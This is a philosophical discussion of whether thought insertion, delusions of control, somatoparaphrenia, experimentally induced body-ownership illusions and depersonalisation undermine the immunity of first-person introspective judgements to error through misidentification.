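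John Campbell distinguishes two ways a thought can be a person's own. She can be its recipient, who is aware of it in her own mind, or its author, who produced it. Normally she is both. Campbell borrows the psychologist Christopher Frith's idea that the brain monitors thinking in much the way the comparator model describes for movement. If the monitoring fails, a thought may occur without the usual signs that she produced it, and she may reasonably conclude that somebody else did. On this account, she is right that someone produced the thought but wrong about who did.

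Coliva (2002), in *Thought insertion and immunity to error through misidentification*, denies that thought insertion is a counterexample to the immunity of introspective judgements. In a reply to Campbell the same year, *On What There Really Is to Our Notion of Ownership*, she argues that the person who is aware of a thought from the inside must be the person who produces it. Otherwise, a patient who said that the thought "Kill God" in her mind was Chris's might be right. Even if she were wrong, she would only be mistaken about where the thought came from, and doctors should correct her instead of treating her.

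Campbell can answer that doctors treat these patients because no evidence changes the patients' minds. Coliva's main claim depends on what "producing" a thought means. If it means that the thought arises in one's own mind, nobody can be aware of a thought she did not produce. If it means thinking the thought on purpose, people are often aware of thoughts they did not produce, such as a jingle that keeps running through their heads. They don't think the jingle is someone else's thought, though, so a missing sense of agency cannot fully explain thought insertion.

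### Is denying a thought a misidentification?

Salje argues that a patient who disowns a thought does not make the kind of mistake that would threaten the immunity. She borrows Frédérique de Vignemont's distinction between false positives, in which a person ascribes to herself something that is true of someone else, and false negatives, in which she fails to ascribe to herself something that is true of her. The immunity of introspective judgements rules out false positives, such as taking another person's headache for one's own, but the patient's mistake is a false negative. The patient may well be identifying someone when she decides that the thought is Eamonn Andrews's. However, that shows only that she has to identify someone to ascribe the thought to another person, not that healthy people have to do so to ascribe their thoughts to themselves.

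Thought insertion is a bigger problem for Shoemaker's explanation of the immunity, because patients know of a thought by introspection but fail to recognise that they are thinking it. Salje thinks we can learn little from this about how introspection works, since drugs, self-deception or brain damage might all interfere with the step from noticing a thought to judging "I am thinking this". She concludes that introspection presents a person to herself as herself "providing that all goes well". This is a considerable concession, because the immunity, if it survives, then needs another explanation.

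Palmira, in *Immunity, Thought Insertion, and The First-Person Concept*, rejects the appeal to false negatives, arguing that a denial can also be a misidentification. The example comes from Hu (2017), in *The Epistemology of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*. A visitor to Yellowstone believes, with some justification, that the place where he is standing is not in the Rocky Mountains. He knows that something is in the Rockies but is mistaken about which place is. A patient could make a similar mistake if introspection gave her reason to think that someone authored the thought, and if new evidence could remove her reason for adding "but not me" without removing the first reason.

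Hu imagines a patient who denies that she authored a thought in her mind, then learns that her illness distorts her introspection. According to Hu, she loses her reason for the denial but still has reason to think that somebody authored the thought. Palmira replies that the patient now has reason to doubt everything she believes by introspection, including that somebody authored the thought. In Palmira's view, she can keep that belief only by assuming that every thought has an author, so introspection alone does not support it.

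Perhaps this is only a background assumption, like the assumption that there is an external world. Palmira answers that Hu's example then works on one theory of how experience justifies beliefs and fails on another, and that a good counterexample should not depend on which theory we choose. This seems too strict, because a defence against the example would depend on the same choice.

Palmira's positive account is more persuasive. Patients with thought insertion use "I" competently, and they use it for the person in whose mind the thought occurs, so "I" refers to the thought's recipient. When the woman at the window denies that she authored the thought, she has the right person in mind but is wrong about what that person did. Humpston, in *Privileged Access and the Agent in Thought Insertion*, describes a similar account by Young, who calls the patient's error "mispredication".

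If this is right, introspection guarantees only that a person is having a thought, not that she produced it. Healthy people can make the opposite mistake and believe they produced something that came from someone else. A songwriter may be sure that she invented a tune she heard years ago. She is right that someone composed it but wrong about who.

The blog post *Thought insertion and immunity to error* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2014) proposes that the patient is aware of herself thinking a thought, as anyone would be, and that something extra, rather than something missing, estranges her from it. The post compares this to an account of the Capgras delusion, in which people believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. The comparison does not clearly help, because Capgras is usually explained by the loss of the emotional response that a familiar face normally produces. One of the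 patients Salje quotes said that her own thoughts might have had the same content but "the feeling isn't the same", which could mean that something was missing or that something had been added.

### Movements under someone else's control

People with delusions of control believe that an outside force is moving their bodies. A woman whom the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described in 1970 said that her hand reached for a comb but that she did not control it. She watched it move and compared herself to a puppet, though she never doubted that the hand was hers. Patients with delusions do not simply tend to disown movements, however. In the experiment by Daprati and her colleagues, they were too ready to claim an experimenter's hand as their own. Their judgements seem to depend on whether they feel the movement or see it.

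Mellor's patient learned what her hand was doing by watching it, whereas most people who reach for a comb know what they are doing without looking. She seems to have lost what Anscombe called knowledge without observation, and with it the sense that she was doing the reaching. This fits Anscombe's view that such knowledge is part of acting intentionally. The case is harder for Rödl, who holds that acting and knowing that one is acting are one reality. He has to say that the woman was not acting at all, although her hand moved as people's hands do when they want to comb their hair.

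### A touch in someone else's hand

After a stroke, some people insist that a limb, usually the left hand, is not theirs. If they say it belongs to a particular other person, the condition is called somatoparaphrenia. Baier and Karnath found it in six of 79 people newly admitted to hospital with damage to the right side of the brain. Three believed the limb was their doctor's, two that it was their wife's, and one that it belonged to a patient in the same room.

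Lane and Liang (2011) build their case in *Self-Consciousness and Immunity* on FB, a woman studied by Gabriella Bottini and her colleagues. FB said that her left hand was her niece's and that she felt nothing in it. The experimenters blindfolded her and told her before each trial whether they were about to touch her right hand, her left hand or her niece's hand. She felt nothing when they announced her left hand and touched it, but she said she felt the touch when they announced her niece's hand and touched the same left hand. On 36 trials they announced a touch but did not touch her, and she never claimed to feel one, so she was not just agreeing with whatever they said.

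Lane and Liang accept that every sensation belongs to the person who is introspectively aware of it, but they deny that she must also represent it as her own. In their view, FB knew by introspection that someone felt a touch and wrongly took that person to be her niece.

A simpler description is that FB felt a touch and was wrong about whose hand she felt it in. Lane and Liang object that this makes it sound as if she were observing the hand from outside, when she was aware of it from inside and was baffled. They prefer the description "I am introspectively aware of my niece's sensation". But her bafflement fits either description, and she reported feeling the touches. If she had thought only her niece felt them, she should have said she felt nothing.

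Lane and Liang also argue that the trials differed only in whom FB expected the experimenters to touch, so this must explain why she felt the touch on some trials and not others. However, the announcement may also have directed her attention. FB believed that the hand on her left was her niece's, so she may not have known where to attend when she heard "your left hand", but known when she heard "your niece's hand". This is speculative, but a hand's position can affect whether people feel a touch on it. Two other patients regained sensation in a disowned hand when experimenters moved it across to the right side of the body, yet they still denied that it was theirs.

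Even if Lane and Liang are right about FB, her error is a false negative, which Salje would say does not threaten the immunity. Lane and Liang's other main case is meant to be a false positive. Valeria Petkova and Henrik Ehrsson fixed cameras to an experimenter's head and showed the pictures to each of 20 volunteers through a headset. The volunteer stood facing the experimenter and so saw his own body from the experimenter's position, while the two squeezed each other's right hands. When they squeezed in time with each other, several volunteers remarked that they had been shaking hands with themselves. The volunteers' skin also showed a stronger stress response when a knife came near the experimenter's wrist than near their own.

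Lane and Liang conclude that the volunteers took themselves to be the agents of squeezes that the experimenter made. But each volunteer was squeezing too, so he was right to feel that he was squeezing. He was wrong about which of the hands in view was his. He judged that by sight, like the people who mistook a hand on a television screen for their own, so his mistake threatens the immunity no more than theirs does. The volunteers could also tell the two arms apart throughout, so their remark probably described a striking impression rather than a belief.

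Lane and Liang report a more troubling case in a footnote. The researcher Roland Zahn told them about a patient with a metabolic problem in the right temporal lobe who would become aware of an object before it was obvious who was seeing it. To recognise the experience as their own, the patient had to take a second step and relate the object to the person seeing it. The only evidence comes from clinical interviews, though there were several and the condition lasted at least two months. If the description is accurate, a person can be conscious of an object without yet being aware that she is the one seeing it. But the second step, like recognising oneself in a mirror, already requires some self-awareness.

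### Depersonalisation

People with depersonalisation feel detached from their thoughts, bodies and actions. One patient reported feeling her legs move but said that "they don't feel like mine". Unlike FB, people with this condition don't generally believe that their limbs belong to anyone else.

Gallagher thinks people feel that their bodies are their own, while Bermúdez thinks they only judge it. Depersonalised patients are better evidence on this question than FB, because a depersonalised patient still judges that her legs are hers, yet something about how they feel has changed. That favours Gallagher, but Bermúdez could reply that her legs feel numb or mechanical, and that she describes this by saying they don't feel like hers.

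Zahavi argues that such reports make sense only if experiences normally seem to be one's own. He adds that an experience that seems alien is still present to the patient in the first person, so for-me-ness can vary in strength but never disappear. Sá Pereira answers with a dilemma from Knappik. If mineness cannot fail, its failure cannot be what is wrong with these patients, and if it can fail, not every experience has it. Phenomenologists can avoid the dilemma by saying, as Guillot suggested, that for-me-ness remains while mineness fails. But then they can no longer claim that every experience has mineness, and depersonalisation gives them no positive evidence for for-me-ness, because it includes only cases in which for-me-ness is supposed to be present.

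Sá Pereira also argues from the variety of the symptoms. Patients may report emotional numbness, flat mental images, a body that seems the wrong size or a fragmented sense of time. Some feel very detached from themselves and hardly at all from the world, while others feel the reverse. He argues that the symptoms should be much more uniform if a single global feature of consciousness had failed. He concludes that several partly independent processes fail in different combinations, and that patients describe the result as losing themselves.

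The variety of symptoms counts against theorists who blame one global disturbance, though not decisively, since one illness, such as influenza, can produce different symptoms in different people. It counts less against Zahavi, who does not think that for-me-ness has failed. It does suggest that different processes underlie feeling that a limb is one's own, feeling that one is acting, and being moved by what happens, so calling all three "mineness" hides a difference between them.

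Sá Pereira quotes Adam Bradley's suggestion that depersonalised people still have emotions, but that their emotions no longer move them in the usual way. A woman may feel joy when she sees someone she loves, yet not be drawn to do anything that joy normally prompts. She is unmoved, and may even say that she feels no joy. On this view, an experience feels like one's own partly because it influences what one goes on to think and do.

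Sá Pereira also cites Rosenthal for the view that in depersonalisation a conscious experience continues without the higher-order state that normally links it to the person. This is hard to reconcile with Rosenthal's theory, which holds that a state is conscious only if one has a higher-order thought about it. Rosenthal would do better to say that the patient has the usual unnoticed thought that she is feeling her legs move, and that something else makes them seem strange.

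### How far ownership, agency and undergoing come apart

People can lose the sense of controlling a movement while still recognising the limb as theirs. Mellor's patient, for example, knew that the hand reaching for the comb was hers. People can also disown a limb without losing sensation in it, as did the patients who regained feeling in a disowned hand. But none of these people clearly had a feeling or thought while denying that they were the one having it. Saks was having the ideas that she attributed to the houses, and FB said that she felt the touches. Zahn's patient comes closest, but was slow to recognise whose experience it was rather than wrong about it.

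This helps the followers of Wittgenstein and Shoemaker if they claim immunity only for judgements about what a person undergoes. "I'm in pain" is such a judgement. "I'm counting" also implies that the speaker is doing the counting, so a patient who believed that someone else was counting in her mind would deny it. The existence claim still holds in both cases. The shop assistant could in principle be wrong about whether she is the one counting, but it does not follow that she finds someone counting and takes that person to be herself.

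These reports don't support the ubiquity claim, because they all come from people who were reflecting on their experience, either to answer questions about it or to describe it later. Even if no one can sincerely report a pain and deny feeling it, this may be only because anyone who reports a pain has already thought of it as something she feels. The evidence is worse for the claim that every experience also *feels* like one's own, and on this point it fits Sá Pereira's view better than Zahavi's earlier talk of mineness.

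Cassam faces a different difficulty. The depersonalised patient feels her legs moving, and presumably feels them as solid things among others, but they don't feel like part of her. So feeling a body from the inside as a physical object is not enough for feeling it as oneself. Cassam could agree, since he also requires a person to be aware of her body as the thing that thinks and feels. But the patient seems to have lost that awareness, at least for her legs, and she can still say "I".
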